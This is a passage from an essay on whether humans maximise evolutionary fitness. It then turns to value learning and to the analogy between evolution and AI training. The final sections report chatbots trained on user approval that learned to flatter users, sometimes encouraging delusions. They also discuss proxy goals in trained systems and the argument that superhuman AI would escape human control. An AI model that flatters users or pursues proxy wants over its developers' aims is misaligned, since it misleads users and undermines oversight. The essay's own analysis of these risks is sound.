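Tyler's usual explanation was that people have mistaken expectations. Just as a chess program can lose because its search is limited, people can misjudge what will bring them descendants. This explains why parents might give a sick child a harmful remedy, but not why couples use contraception, since they know what it does. Tyler could say that these couples' desires are mistaken instead of their beliefs. He treated plants similarly, saying that they "expect" the world to stay much as it was for their ancestors. This makes sense, and in Rayo and Robson's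 model an inherited liking does carry information about past winters. But an "expectation" that stays the same after the person learns the truth is what Yudkowsky means by an adaptation, so the two sides would then disagree only about words.

Tyler also suggested that contraception need not lower fitness if parents use it to raise a few well-equipped children, but the Swedish register data are evidence against this being generally true of modern family sizes.

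He used **self-deception** to answer people who say they don't care about fitness. People want to seem altruistic, and they seem so most convincingly when they believe it, so he compared consciousness to a public relations department. This is a reasonable warning about introspection, but it only justifies discounting what people say. A hidden wish for descendants should still affect what they do, especially when they could have more children easily and privately.

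The critic also thought Tyler had confused psychological selfishness with genetic selfishness. A mother who sits up with her sick child is psychologically altruistic, even though her care helps to spread her genes. A man who avoids having children because they are a burden makes his genes less likely to spread, but he is psychologically selfish. Both people's behaviour can be explained without assuming a secret motive.

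Finally, Tyler described some people, such as nuns and priests, as **hijacked by ideas**. Human brains are flexible enough to pick up ideas by imitation, and a believer's efforts may help an idea spread without adding to the believer's descendants. Tyler regarded such minds as malfunctioning and attributed suicide to similar failures, such as brain damage and disease. Doctors can detect a brain tumour without knowing how many children the patient has, but a healthy nun who carries out her plans shows no independent sign of a fault. If childlessness is the only evidence that an idea has hijacked her, no evidence could disprove the explanation. It would be testable if it specified which ideas should have this effect, such as those that people learn more from strangers than from their parents.

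### A utility function for anything

The same problem came up more precisely under a 2010 post by Kaj Sotala, *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*. Sotala accepted that some immensely complicated utility function could represent a person's preferences, but doubted that it would be a useful model. He preferred theories of how people reach decisions, such as decision field theory, in which a person's attention moves between the possible results of each option until one option has built up enough of a lead.

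Suppose a coin toss decides the outcome. Option A pays 200 on heads and loses 200 on tails, while option B loses 500 on heads and pays 500 on tails. If utility is the amount won or lost, both options have an expected utility of zero. A person who happens to dwell on heads will choose A, but the next day she may dwell on tails and choose B. The theory also predicts that people in a hurry will stick with the status quo more often.

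Tyler replied that anyone could turn such a theory into a utility function with a simple wrapper. Let M be any model that takes in what a person has sensed and gives out an action. At each moment, list all the possible actions, a, and score them as follows:

U(a) = 1 if a is the action M gives, and 0 otherwise

The wrapped model then chooses the action with the highest score. It always does what M does, so every agent that M could describe is a utility maximizer.

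The construction works equally well for a mother of eight, a nun and a thermostat. Critics pointed out that it would even turn atoms into agents that want to jiggle at random. They also objected that the wrapper needs a person's action as an input before it can assign any utility. Strictly speaking, the wrapper can still predict behaviour, but all of its predictions come from M. Sotala made this point when he said that the underlying model would still be the interesting part. Tyler valued the format because it allowed comparisons between very different agents. But if each agent's function only records what that agent does, comparing the functions just means comparing the behaviour.

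The claim that humans have a utility function is therefore nearly empty unless something limits what the function can contain. Kim Sterelny makes the same point about economic models in *From fitness to utility*, and adds that even an accurate function can be uninformative. For example, many parents in East Asia have preferred sons, but including a strong preference for sons in their utility function doesn't explain where the preference came from.

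The fitness model meets part of this demand by fixing the utility of each outcome in advance as the expected number of grandchildren. But it also has to restrict the beliefs it attributes to people. Suppose a woman can take a well-paid job in the city, where she would have two grandchildren, or a badly paid one near her mother, where she would have three. The model predicts that she will stay near her mother, whatever the city job pays. If she leaves, a defender of the model can say she must have expected four grandchildren in the city. If defenders can attribute any belief to her after seeing what she did, no decision can count against the model.

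On the literal reading, researchers could solve this problem by measuring her beliefs separately. They could ask how many grandchildren she expects in each place, correct her if she is wrong, and see whether she changes her plans. The as-if reading doesn't depend on her beliefs, so researchers have to test it against births and deaths, as the studies of birth spacing among foragers did.

### What a deliberate maximizer would be like

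*Thou Art Godshatter*, another essay by Yudkowsky, describes an agent that cares only about inclusive fitness and so would have sex only to reproduce. After menopause, a woman with such a mind would look after her grandchildren until she became a net drain on the family, and then kill herself. Yudkowsky thinks such a mind is possible in principle, but that in humans "one pure utility function splintered into a thousand shards of desire" because selection took an easier route. When our ancestors began to plan, it was simpler for their brains to plan how to get the rewards they already sought than to replace them all with a single goal.

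This account can also become too flexible. One participant in a later discussion complained that a theory with hundreds of small inherited desires could predict anything, yet still could not explain why a man would help strangers by donating sperm instead of paying for mosquito nets. Yudkowsky's side, like Tyler's, therefore has to list people's wants before looking at the behaviour the list is meant to explain, because a list made afterwards could be fitted to any behaviour.

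Nate Soares (2022), in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, uses a series of imaginary offers to argue that people don't have fitness as their goal. In one, a surgeon will replace your enjoyment of art and beautiful scenery with reasoning that is better at finding safe places with plenty of food, and will make up for any loss in your attractiveness to partners. In another, you will die at once, and something made from your atoms will spread your genes as effectively as possible. Soares expects most people to refuse both. He also asks whether parents would stop caring about their children if the children moved from flesh to silicon and no longer had genes.

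People may refuse the offers because they are afraid of brain surgery, so refusal is weaker evidence against fitness maximising than it seems. One reader also argued that a secret fitness maximiser would refuse too, because admitting the goal would put off partners and friends. This argument explains only public refusals, unless people also deceive themselves about their goal. The offers also can't test the as-if reading, because no ancestor ever had to choose between love for a child and the child's genes.

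Shoshannah Tekofsky's *Some humans are fitness maximizers* (2022) disputed Soares's conclusion. She described people who choose partners for their health and how good a parent they would be, and who give up careers that would leave no room for a family. She wrote that these people are a minority now but will become more common, because sex and status no longer lead to many children on their own. She also replaced the surgery with pills, to remove the fear of surgery. One pill would make healthy food delicious and unhealthy food disgusting. She thought most people would accept at least one.

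A reader said he would gladly take the food pill, but to lose weight and live longer, and that he hadn't thought about having more children. His reply shows a flaw in the test. Health helps people get so many things they want that taking the pill is weak evidence that they want any particular one. A pill that made people less healthy but gave them more children would much better distinguish a desire for children from a desire for health.

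Tekofsky also drew on her own experience. During her first pregnancy, she began to feel that she was part of an organism stretching across generations, and that her own needs came second to those of her bloodline. Another reader thought this counted against her argument. Someone who was maximising inclusive fitness would already have cared about her relatives in proportion to how closely they were related to her. A first cousin is a quarter as closely related to a woman as her own child is, whether or not she is pregnant. Concern that begins with pregnancy looks more like a mother's love for her child, which selection favoured because it kept children alive.

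Tekofsky later marked the essay as deprecated and withdrew its thesis. She explained that she had used "optimizer" in its everyday sense and had relied on her own inner feeling of optimizing. In the everyday sense, a student who studies at every opportunity is optimizing for grades even if he spends one evening a week with his girlfriend. In the strict sense, he is optimizing for grades only if that evening also improves them. The people she described do exist, and how many there are matters for predicting future birth rates. But a woman who wants five children and also wants them to be happy has at least two goals, and she would refuse a sixth child if having it harmed the other five enough.

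### Sperm banks and adopted children

Sperm donation is a good practical test of whether men try to have as many descendants as possible, because it could give a man many children he doesn't have to raise. Sperm banks pay donors, whereas men with that goal would compete to donate and might even pay to do so.

One reader of Soares's essay looked into sperm donation and found it a harder way to have children than it seems. Sperm banks accept only 1% to 10% of applicants, and customers pass over many of the men who are accepted. Donors also have to give samples regularly and abstain from orgasm in between, which makes it harder to find a partner. But an applicant with a 5% chance of acceptance, who would have ten children if accepted, could expect half a child from applying, which is a lot for so little effort. The low acceptance rate therefore can't explain why so few men apply, which is what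 matters for the test.

Fertility doctors who secretly used their own sperm to treat patients come closest to being fitness maximisers, but the writer Gwern Branwen argued in reply to Tekofsky that even they fell far short. As far as he knew, none had bribed other doctors to use his sperm or spent any of his own money to have more offspring, although a doctor's lifetime savings could pay for a dozen surrogate pregnancies. Tekofsky had thought surrogacy was mostly illegal, as it is in much of Europe, and the doctors may also have feared exposure. But someone whose only goal was to have descendants would have looked for a country where surrogacy was legal. The doctors seem to have used an opportunity their job gave them without organising their lives around having offspring.

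Adoption is the opposite case, in which parents have a child to love but no new descendant. Adoptive parents usually know that the child is unrelated to them, yet many love it as deeply as any parent could. This love makes little sense on the literal reading, but it is easy to understand if affection grows from holding a baby, feeding it and watching it grow up. In a small band, a child that someone raised from infancy was usually their own or a relative's.

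| Situation | More descendants? | Satisfies older wants? | Usual response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex with contraception | No | Yes, for sex and closeness | Very popular |
| Sperm donation | Yes | Hardly | Few men volunteer |
| Raising an unrelated adopted child | No | Yes, for a child to care for | Strong attachment |

In each case, people respond to the older want instead of the number of descendants. Many couples still go through years of fertility treatment before they consider adoption, which suggests that they want a biological child. But that want is one among several, and few people pursue it beyond a handful of children.

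### Whether selection ever aimed at fitness

Both sides in these exchanges usually spoke as if evolution had optimized humans for fitness, and argued over how well. Sotala, in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), rejects that assumption. He imagines breeding 100 moths for pale wings, with one gene variant for pale colour and another for dark. The pale variant makes up 60% of the copies at the start. He lets all the palest moths breed, along with three-quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the darkest.

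If each breeding moth passes on 100 gene copies, the pale variant leaves 45 copies for every one it started with and the dark variant leaves 32.5, so the pale variant's share rises from 60% to 67.5%. The figures 45 and 32.5 are the variants' fitnesses, and they measure how strongly the breeder favours pale wings. But it would be odd to say he was breeding for fitness, since he wanted pale moths.

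The same equations apply if birds do the selecting, and the favoured trait can then reverse. When soot blackened English cities, dark moths became common because birds had more trouble seeing them, and pale moths returned when the air cleared. *Concepts of fitness and selection* (2013) supports the technical part of Sotala's case. It examines four definitions of fitness and argues that each can measure the intensity of selection, so biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

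Sotala concludes that selection gave people many separate desires, including to have sex, to have children and to look after children, even other people's. Most people still act on these desires, so he thinks modern life has not broken the link between them and what selection favoured. He adds that contraception is less new than it seems, because people have long limited their families by infanticide. In one study of the Ayoreo, foragers in Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Sex alone was never enough to produce surviving children, because babies die unless somebody wants to care for them.

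The number of infant deaths among the Ayoreo can't by itself show whether the as-if reading is right. These parents lived in conditions closer to the ancestral ones and still killed some of their infants, which could count against it. But many of the infants were born during brief affairs, before the mother had settled with a partner. If a fatherless baby was likely to die anyway, or to endanger later children, killing it may not have reduced the mother's total number of surviving descendants.

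The main reply to Sotala accepts most of his biology but distinguishes the breeder from the birds. A breeder could pick a preferred colour at random, and the moths' fitness would depend on his choice. In nature, a colour spreads because it helps moths survive and reproduce in their surroundings. Survival and reproduction therefore describe what selection favours better than any particular colour does. The reply seems right, since it explains why the favoured colour changed when the soot arrived, but it doesn't follow that moths or people have reproduction as a goal.

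Another reader pointed out that following evolved rules could, in principle, amount to maximizing fitness. Animals that move between climates can evolve a rule such as "grow long fur if it's cold, and short fur otherwise", and a long enough list of such rules would cover every situation. But the list would need an impossibly large brain, and rules that animals never use decay over generations. Selection for fitness therefore leaves animals with a limited set of traits that worked in the conditions their ancestors met.

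Sotala was responding to an argument citing human evolution as a warning that a trained AI system may not pursue what its trainers selected for. In a later exchange under the post, he accepted a mild version of the argument, that a desire can persist after its consequences have changed, as the desire for sex has. But he denied that human behaviour has become unrecognizable, since people from thousands of years ago would still understand why we explore, compete and fight disease.

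### Does a growing population count as success?

Jacob Cannell argued in 2023 that humans still do very well by evolution's standard. There are about eight billion people, far more than there have ever been of any other ape. A comment in *Are humans misaligned with evolution* takes up this point and treats cultural values as proxies that human groups adopted because they led to more descendants. The species' wide spread would be surprising if human wants had diverged from fitness.

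Cannell measures the wrong thing, however, because selection changes the relative frequency of gene variants within a population. If one variant goes from 100 carriers to 1,000 while its rival goes from 100 to 3,000, the first has grown tenfold but is outnumbered three to one. A species can also shrink while selection acts on it. In one of Sotala's textbook examples, bushes that grow trunks shade their neighbours and take over, but the resulting forest produces less fruit because each tree puts so much energy into its trunk.

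Cattle are a simpler counterexample. Another participant in the discussion suggested measuring success by total body weight, and noted that only cattle outweigh humans. Cattle are so numerous because people breed them for food, which doesn't show that cows are good at pursuing descendants.

Population growth does support the more modest conclusion that a want can keep producing descendants long after conditions have changed. People invented farming and medicine largely because they wanted to eat and to keep their children alive, and these wants led to vast numbers of descendants in circumstances that no forager had faced. But past growth can't show that such wants will keep producing descendants in countries where couples average fewer than two children.

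### Different models for different societies

Sterelny doesn't have to choose a single description of human motivation, because he treats a scientific model as an exact description of an imaginary system that resembles the real one in some respects. Two models can contradict each other and both be useful if each resembles people in a different way. He compares agents who maximize wealth, agents who cooperate with those who cooperate and punish those who don't, and agents who maximize fitness. When wealth is what people most need to raise children, wealth maximizers and fitness maximizers will often act alike, so observing people's behaviour won't show which model is better.

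He thinks the fitness model has been most successful in small traditional societies, although people there don't plan for grandchildren either. !Kung mothers plan for well-fed, well-behaved children, and raising such children tends to give them more descendants. Men on the island of Mer, in the Torres Strait, win esteem by hunting turtles, using some shop-bought equipment. Selection can't have shaped hunting with modern gear, but the hunters may still be raising their fitness by learning what earns respect in their community.

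Sterelny also explains what keeps wants close to fitness in such societies. Children learn most of their values from their parents and their parents' close associates. If a family's values lead it to have few children, few people inherit those values. Groups with harmful customs may also lose out to other groups, though he acknowledges that biologists disagree about how much this mattered.

Both filters weaken in large societies, where people learn values from teachers, colleagues and strangers. Personal experience doesn't replace the filters. A farmer who is wrong about the weather loses his crop and learns from it, but a lawyer who wants a partnership more than a third child gets no signal that anything is wrong. She may pursue the partnership skilfully and enjoy it when she gets it. Sterelny recommends modelling people like her as maximising utility, without assuming that what they want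 will raise their fitness.

This supplies the mechanism missing from Tyler's idea of hijacking, without treating nuns or lawyers as broken. It predicts that what people want will differ most from what maximises their fitness where they learn least from their parents. But Sterelny's division is too neat, because the fitness model is only an approximation even in small societies. In most of the farming populations that researchers have studied, women had fewer children than would have given them the most surviving children.

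### What remains of the three readings

The literal claim that humans maximise fitness fails as a general account of people. Its defenders can say that people who deny wanting more descendants are deceiving themselves, but this doesn't explain why so few men try to donate sperm, or why parents love children they know to be unrelated. A few individuals might still pursue only fitness, but none of the candidates proposed in these discussions came close to doing so, and Tekofsky withdrew the one she had proposed.

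The as-if reading is defensible in Hanson's form, as a rough description of behaviour in conditions like those in which people evolved, but Tyler's extension of it to modern life is not. If he allows expectations to include whatever would make a person's behaviour fitness-maximising, the claim is empty, like the wrapper, because it fits any behaviour. If he limits them to what people actually believe, people's use of contraception refutes it.

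The historical reading holds up best; Tyler, Yudkowsky and Sotala all accept that people have their basic desires because these helped their ancestors reproduce. It explains far less about wants that people pick up from those around them, such as wanting exactly two children.

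## Using the model to describe human values

Advising a person, or building a machine to serve her, requires some description of what she values. That description could be based on the number of descendants she will leave, the wants her choices reveal, the happiness she reports, or what she would endorse after careful reflection. Evolution connects all of these, since people's wants and feelings exist largely because they helped earlier generations leave descendants, but the different descriptions can still lead to opposite advice.

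### One couple and four advisers

Suppose Ana and Ben, both 36, have two healthy children and are deciding whether to have a third. They have secure jobs and a small flat. They consult four advisers, each with a different aim.

The first adviser counts **descendants** and tells Ana and Ben to have a third child. If each of their children has 1.7 children, the average in the Swedish study, they will have 3.4 grandchildren with two children and 5.1 with three. The same calculation favours a fourth and a fifth. He would advise them to stop only when another birth put Ana or her other children in enough danger to lower the expected total, and he would also tell Ben to donate sperm.

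The second adviser looks at the **wants shown in their choices**. Ana and Ben have kept the cot through two moves, but Ana has just renewed her contraceptive implant, and they turned down a larger flat. These choices show what they preferred given the prices they faced and what they believed. They might have chosen differently if childcare cost half as much. Schulz (2025), in *Intraspecific economics*, adds that people choose things for reasons unrelated to how much they value them, such as where an item is or what they did last time. The cot may still be in the cupboard because nobody got round to selling it. On balance, this adviser tells them to stop at two for now.

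The third adviser wants to raise Ana and Ben's **reported happiness**. The evidence on third births is thin, but German parents reported no gain in happiness from a third child, so she tentatively advises the couple to stop at two.

The fourth adviser asks what they would **endorse on reflection**, if they knew the survey results, had spent a week looking after three small children and had time to talk when they weren't tired. Suppose Ana realizes she wants a third child because she loved growing up in a crowded house, and still wants one after learning that it probably won't make her happier. Suppose Ben realizes he was reluctant because of a fear about money, which disappears when he goes through their accounts. This adviser would tell them to have a third child and no more. Another couple might reach the opposite conclusion by the same process.

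| Aim | Advice to Ana and Ben | What would change the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Descendants | Have a third, then consider a fourth | A birth so dangerous that it lowers the expected total |
| Wants shown in choices | Stop at two for now | Different choices once childcare or housing is cheaper |
| Reported happiness | Probably stop at two | Evidence of a lasting gain for parents like them |
| Endorsement on reflection | Have a third and stop | Finding that their reasons rest on a mistake |

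When Ana and Ben were childless and trying for a baby, all four advisers would probably have encouraged them, so their advice would not have revealed their aims. Even now, the first and fourth advisers give the same advice, and they would disagree only about whether to have a fourth child.

Reflection seems the best aim of the four, because it can take account of the other three. Ana can give her happiness or her hope of grandchildren as much weight as she thinks it deserves. But reflection is also the hardest to measure, because nobody can give a couple all the relevant facts and unlimited time, and their conclusion might depend on which facts they hear first.

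### From evolved to valuable

Ana probably loves children because this love helped her ancestors to leave descendants. The adviser who counts descendants might cite this to defend his aim, but to conclude that Ana ought to want descendants, he also needs the premise that people ought to pursue whatever result led selection to favour their wants. The philosopher David Hume noticed in the eighteenth century that writers often move from what is the case to what ought to be without justifying the step.

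The missing premise is hard to believe. Jealousy and hostility to strangers may have spread for the same reason as love, so if the premise were true, Ana would have to encourage them in herself whenever they might still bring her descendants. The cause of a thing's existence also doesn't usually settle what it should do. If Ana's parents had her so that someone would take over the family shop, that would explain why she exists but wouldn't oblige her to become a shopkeeper. The case for an obligation is even weaker with selection, because selection has no intentions.

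*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says people have no duty to give up love and become fitness maximizers. It also says that love's origins are no reason to think less of it, just as a child is no less wonderful for growing by chemical processes.

Facts about evolution can still give Ana reasons to act when combined with something she already wants. If she hopes to live to 90, the fact that her appetite for sugar evolved when sugar was scarce gives her a reason to distrust that appetite. This reason depends on her hope of a long life, so someone without that hope could accept the same biology and keep eating as much sugar as before.

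### Why happiness is not enough either

Happiness seems a better candidate than expected grandchildren for what people ultimately want, because people do care about it. In *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* (2007), Yudkowsky argues that it is only one value among several. He recalls the futurist Greg Stock predicting that pills would one day give people the joy of scientific discovery without the work. Yudkowsky agreed that such pills were probably possible but said he would never take one, even if it felt better than making a real discovery.

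Yudkowsky argues that even if people usually do what makes them happy, it doesn't follow that happiness is all they value. A man who takes a painkiller so that he can finish an essay values the relief for its own sake, but he values the essay too. To reduce all value to happiness, one would have to show that happiness is the only result that ever matters to people. It isn't enough for happiness to always be one of the results, or even the most important one.

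Yudkowsky thinks the full value of a discovery requires both a real discovery and a person who enjoys it. He doesn't claim that things matter apart from anyone's experience, and he sees no value in a screensaver that draws beautiful pictures in a locked room where nobody will ever see them.

The philosopher Robert Nozick described a more extreme case in his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He imagined an "experience machine" that could give you any experiences you liked while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. Inside it, you would believe you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought we would have good reason to stay out, because we want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not only to have those experiences.

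Such a machine could give Ana and Ben the experience of raising a delightful third child. If it worked, the adviser who cares only about happiness would have to recommend it over both a real child and no child. Ana would probably refuse, because she wants a real child.

One reader of Yudkowsky's essay objected that if Yudkowsky values something that others don't, valuing it must make him happy. The reader suggested that the final reason for any action is, by convention, happiness. This saves the theory that people always seek happiness, but only by making it compatible with anything they might do. Tyler's wrapper had the same flaw, since it made every agent a utility maximizer.

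A better objection is that people may refuse the machine because they distrust it or are attached to the life they have. To test this, suppose Ana learns that she has always been in the machine and can leave for a real life she knows nothing about. If she would rather stay, she probably refused to enter in the first case partly for reasons other than wanting a real life. Some people would gladly choose the machine in either case, and the thought experiment doesn't prove them wrong. But it is strong evidence against the claim that everyone already values happiness alone.

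Stock's imagined pill separates joy from discovery, much as contraception separates sex from descendants. In both cases, a quantity that helps explain what people want is not itself what they want.

### What evolution adds when the evidence is behaviour

Even an adviser who rejects having descendants as an aim can use evolutionary knowledge to work out what people value. Behaviour alone is ambiguous, because each choice depends on wants, beliefs and mistakes. Someone who walks past a doctor's surgery may feel well, not know it is there, or be afraid of needles.

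An observer can first use evolution to judge which wants are more likely. Suppose a man carries food to the next village every week. He may be feeding a daughter who lives there, or he may enjoy the walk. If what he does on each visit is twice as likely when he has a daughter there, an observer who starts at even odds will reach eight to one in favour of the daughter after three visits. Another observer, who expects parents to feed their children and so starts at ten to one, will reach 80 to one. But this expectation hinders the second observer if the man has no daughter, because it would then take four equally strong pieces of contrary evidence to make the walk seem more likely.

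This kind of knowledge is most useful for old and widespread wants. We can use it to infer that Ana very likely loves the children she has, but it is much less useful for predicting whether she wants two or three, because people seem to learn how big a family should be largely from those around them.

Evolution can also help identify biases, such as the pull of food within sight that Samuelson and Swinkels describe. Suppose Ben eats cashews on nine evenings out of ten when the bowl is on the table, but on only one in ten when it is in the pantry, and he keeps putting it back there. Counting evenings would suggest that he wants the cashews half the time. An observer who knows about temptation would give more weight to his moving the bowl. But the observer still has to check with Ben, who might move it only because guests are coming. An observer who can dismiss any choice as a bias could attribute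 any wants to him.

Finally, if people are **similar**, what an observer learns about one person is evidence about others. This matters most when their wants conflict.

### Comparing Ana's wants with Ben's

Suppose that after reflection Ana still wants a third child and Ben still doesn't. An adviser might try to work out whose wish is stronger. Say a third child is worth 6 to Ana and −4 to Ben, for a total of 2. If the adviser multiplies all of Ben's utilities by three, the new numbers describe exactly the same choices, but the total becomes 6 − 12 = −6. In standard expected utility theory, none of Ben's choices can show which scale is right.

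Some philosophers and economists hope that shared evolution can solve this problem. Schulz reconstructs their argument by comparing utility functions with livers. Livers work in much the same way in everyone because there is roughly one best way for a liver to work and all humans are closely related. How strongly people want things affects their choices, and so their fitness. We might therefore expect selection and common ancestry to have given everyone a similar utility scale.

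Schulz finds this argument unconvincing as it stands. Even if people are broadly similar, the remaining differences could be large, just as one normal sugar maple leaf can be twice as wide as another. There may also be several equally good ways to build a scale of wants, so different populations could end up with different ones. Selection has produced this kind of difference in haemoglobin production between Tibetan highlanders and other populations. Most importantly, people learn much of what they want from their culture, and may also learn from it how strongly to want those things. A child who hears Stoic lectures about restraint may come to feel losses less intensely than one who hears the biblical story of Jacob, who tore his clothes in grief and refused to be comforted.

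But Schulz thinks that culture can also make comparison easier. In his computer model, ten families settle a valley. Each starts with one of 100 farming methods and one of 100 utility scales, both chosen at random. The scales don't affect behaviour. The family whose method is closest to the best one determines the society's founding myth, which includes that family's method and scale. Families with better methods have more children, and each child copies its parents with small errors, then moves some way towards the method and scale in the myth.

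People in the same society end up with similar scales, although the scales make no difference to anyone's success. The scales spread because people learn them from the same myth that they learn farming from. In one run, nearly everyone ended up with a scale between 70 and 80, and in another between 25 and 35. People could therefore compare the strength of their wants fairly well with their neighbours, but not with people from the other society.

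Families converge faster when people attend more closely to the part of the myth about feelings. If each generation moves halfway towards the myth's scale, a family that starts 40 points away is 5 points away after three generations. At 5% of the way per generation, halving the gap takes about 14 generations.

The convergence is unsurprising, since Schulz built the model so that everyone moves towards the same myth. The model shows that a scale could spread without affecting behaviour. It provides no evidence that people learn how strongly to want things, and Schulz acknowledges that they might learn only how strongly to express their wants. If Ana and Ben grew up in the same culture, his argument gives the adviser some reason to treat their scales as equal until there is evidence to the contrary, but no way to measure them.

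Schulz also warns that a company or government could deliberately teach people a scale that makes them more content with what they have. An adviser who aimed only at reported happiness would have to count this as a success.

### Dearnaley's evolutionary definition of human values

Value learning researchers want AI systems to learn what people value and act on it, so they need to define what the systems should look for. The best-known proposal is Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (2004), which aims at what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up together for longer and were closer to the people they hope to be. An AI would predict these idealized wishes for everyone and act on those that converge. This applies the fourth adviser's method to the whole species.

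In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, Roger Dearnaley finds this definition too vague to start from, because nobody knows whether the process would converge or whether it would have only one end point. He proposes defining human values as the evolved adaptations that shape which outcomes people prefer. These include individual desires, such as wanting all the money in every bank vault in town, and the compromises that let people live together, such as a sense of fairness and the knowledge that others will punish a thief. AI systems would then study human values as a branch of biology.

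He doesn't expect this research to produce a complete utility function. Under evolved moral intuitions, some outcomes, such as the killing of all humans, are clearly worse than others, but many outcomes are left unranked. Many different utility functions fit such a partial ranking. Ana and Ben probably couldn't use it to decide between having a third child and stopping at two, because both choices are well within what human intuitions accept.

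Dearnaley avoids Hume's is-ought problem by using "ought" only to describe what people tend to judge, or to give practical advice. He admits that much of current evolutionary psychology is plausible stories that are hard to test, but claims that the field gives value learning a clear target, which future research would have to describe in detail.

Mismatch is a problem for this definition. Dearnaley imagines an AI deciding whether to respect people's love of sugar even when sugar is killing them. He answers that the AI should discuss with people what they would want if they knew more and had thought longer, which is close to coherent extrapolated volition. A reader pointed this out, and Dearnaley conceded that calling his proposal an alternative to coherent extrapolated volition was an oversimplification. He sees reflection as one evolved human capacity among others, needed mainly when people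 realize that their inherited wants no longer suit their circumstances. But anyone living in a modern city could be in that situation most of the time.

Another reader objected that evolved values conflict with one another and include dangerous ones, such as ambition, the wish to dominate and loyalty to one's own tribe. Dearnaley replied that he means the values that nearly everyone shares, and that in a world with nuclear weapons people should extend the "tribe" to the whole species. This is sensible advice, but it comes from thinking about the consequences of tribalism, not from the evolved intuition, which may well favour the smaller group.

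Readers objected most strongly to what Dearnaley says about AI systems. He treats them as tools, like a beaver's dam, and argues that people evolved to give moral weight to other evolved beings with which they could cooperate. In his view, extending moral weight to machines built to serve us would be a maladaptive mistake, and if the machines were very capable, it could lead to human extinction. One critic answered that if a being can suffer, its suffering matters however it came to exist. The critic suggested storing such systems safely until people could treat them properly, to respect their interests without giving them power.

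Dearnaley calls his view practical advice, not a moral claim. The advice depends on whether giving machines rights would endanger people. That depends on how much power the rights would bring and what the machines want, so whether the machines evolved is at most a clue. If "maladaptive" is meant as a reason in itself, the argument again moves from what selection favoured to what people should do.

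### The analogy from evolution to AI training

Dearnaley's proposal assumes AI systems that already want to learn what people value. Yudkowsky and Soares think present methods won't reliably produce such systems, and their main analogy is human evolution. Developers train AI systems by gradient descent, which makes many small adjustments to the numbers in a network, each meant to improve the network's performance on some measure. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this measure to fitness.

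*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* explains that a squirrel storing nuts to pass on its genes would need to understand winter, hunger and mating, and how they are connected. Squirrels had to survive the winter long before any brain could do this, so selection favoured those with a simple urge to hoard. The supplement explains the human taste for sugar in the same way, since it was easier to connect the brain's existing reward system to a taste than to a concept of nutrition.

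On this argument, gradient descent also strengthens whatever improves performance soonest, which may be a shallow urge that only resembles what the developers wanted. According to a review in Lawfare, the book also argues that training a system to succeed amounts to training it to want things, as when a good chess program reliably protects its queen. Once such systems become far more capable, their odd wants would matter as much as ours do now. The book concludes that if people build superhuman AI, they will lose control of it by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025).

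The supplement's main present-day example is flattery. Developers often trained chatbots on users' approval, and the chatbots learned to flatter people, sometimes to the point of encouraging delusions. They may have acquired an urge to flatter, like the squirrel's urge to hoard, or they may have learned to seek approval itself, which is closer to the training signal. A user who dislikes compliments would help to distinguish the two, because a system that sought approval would stop flattering him once it knew he disliked them. Either way, an AI adviser trained like this might tell Ana whatever she hoped to hear about a third child, which none of the four human advisers was trying to do.

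Some critics reject the whole argument. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* faults Yudkowsky and Soares for relying on an analogy and offering no theory that data could refute. This is a fair complaint about the prediction that AI systems will want something strange, since very many outcomes would fit it. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* disputes the premise that people don't care about fitness, arguing that wanting to pass on one's traits amounts to wanting to propagate one's genes. But a couple who want to see their traits in two children and don't want a third aren't trying to maximize anything.

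Quintin Pope (2023) made a more detailed objection before the book appeared, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. He points out that evolution works on two levels. Selection changes genes, which set up a brain's learning process and its rewards. The brain then learns until it dies. Even at two adjustments a second, it makes over a billion in 20 years, while selection takes a single step. Gradient descent has no such gap, because it directly adjusts the network that will act.

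Pope also thinks the usual comparison between ancestral and modern people is misleading. Yudkowsky and Soares treat the ancestral environment as training and modern life as the test, but modern people grow up with sweets, and their brains learn to like them because eating them is rewarding. In Pope's view, ancestral and modern people are separate training runs of the same kind of system, so the difference between them doesn't show how one trained system behaves when its surroundings change. A better comparison would be a forager who first tasted ice cream at 40, after learning in a different environment.

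Pope concludes that evolution is no evidence about AI. He compares it to a carmaker that used landmines as hubcaps, which gives other carmakers no reason to fear that their cars will explode. His conclusion goes too far, because the same standard would rule out almost every historical comparison in which we understood the causes and they differed somewhat from the present case. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* also calls part of his evolutionary history misleading, including the claim that what other animals learn is lost when a generation dies. That claim matters more to Pope's argument about how suddenly AI abilities will grow than to his argument about values.

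Pope considers learning within a human lifetime a better guide to AI training than evolution, but the comparison is only partly reassuring. A brain's rewards train a person much as developers' rewards train a network, yet Yudkowsky would refuse a pill that triggered those rewards directly, because he learned to care about discovery itself and not the reward that came with it. People are glad that human learning works this way because they share the values it produced. Developers who want a system to care about a specific thing have less reason to be glad if it ends up valuing something else that happened to accompany the reward.

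*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* suggests comparing training with dog breeding. Breeders choose which behaviour to favour and where the animals live, much as developers choose a system's rewards and training data. Many modern breeds rarely attack people unprovoked. Developers also have an advantage over both breeders and natural selection, because a language model already has concepts such as human welfare, and training might attach its motives to them. Genes could not easily instil a desire for something as abstract as fitness.

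The essay doesn't claim this settles the matter. A model can understand human welfare without caring about it, and superintelligent dogs might replace their owners with more affectionate ones. Breeders and developers also select based on the behaviour they observe. If a system would behave the same way during training whether it cared about approval or about really helping, rewarding that behaviour won't determine which it comes to care about.

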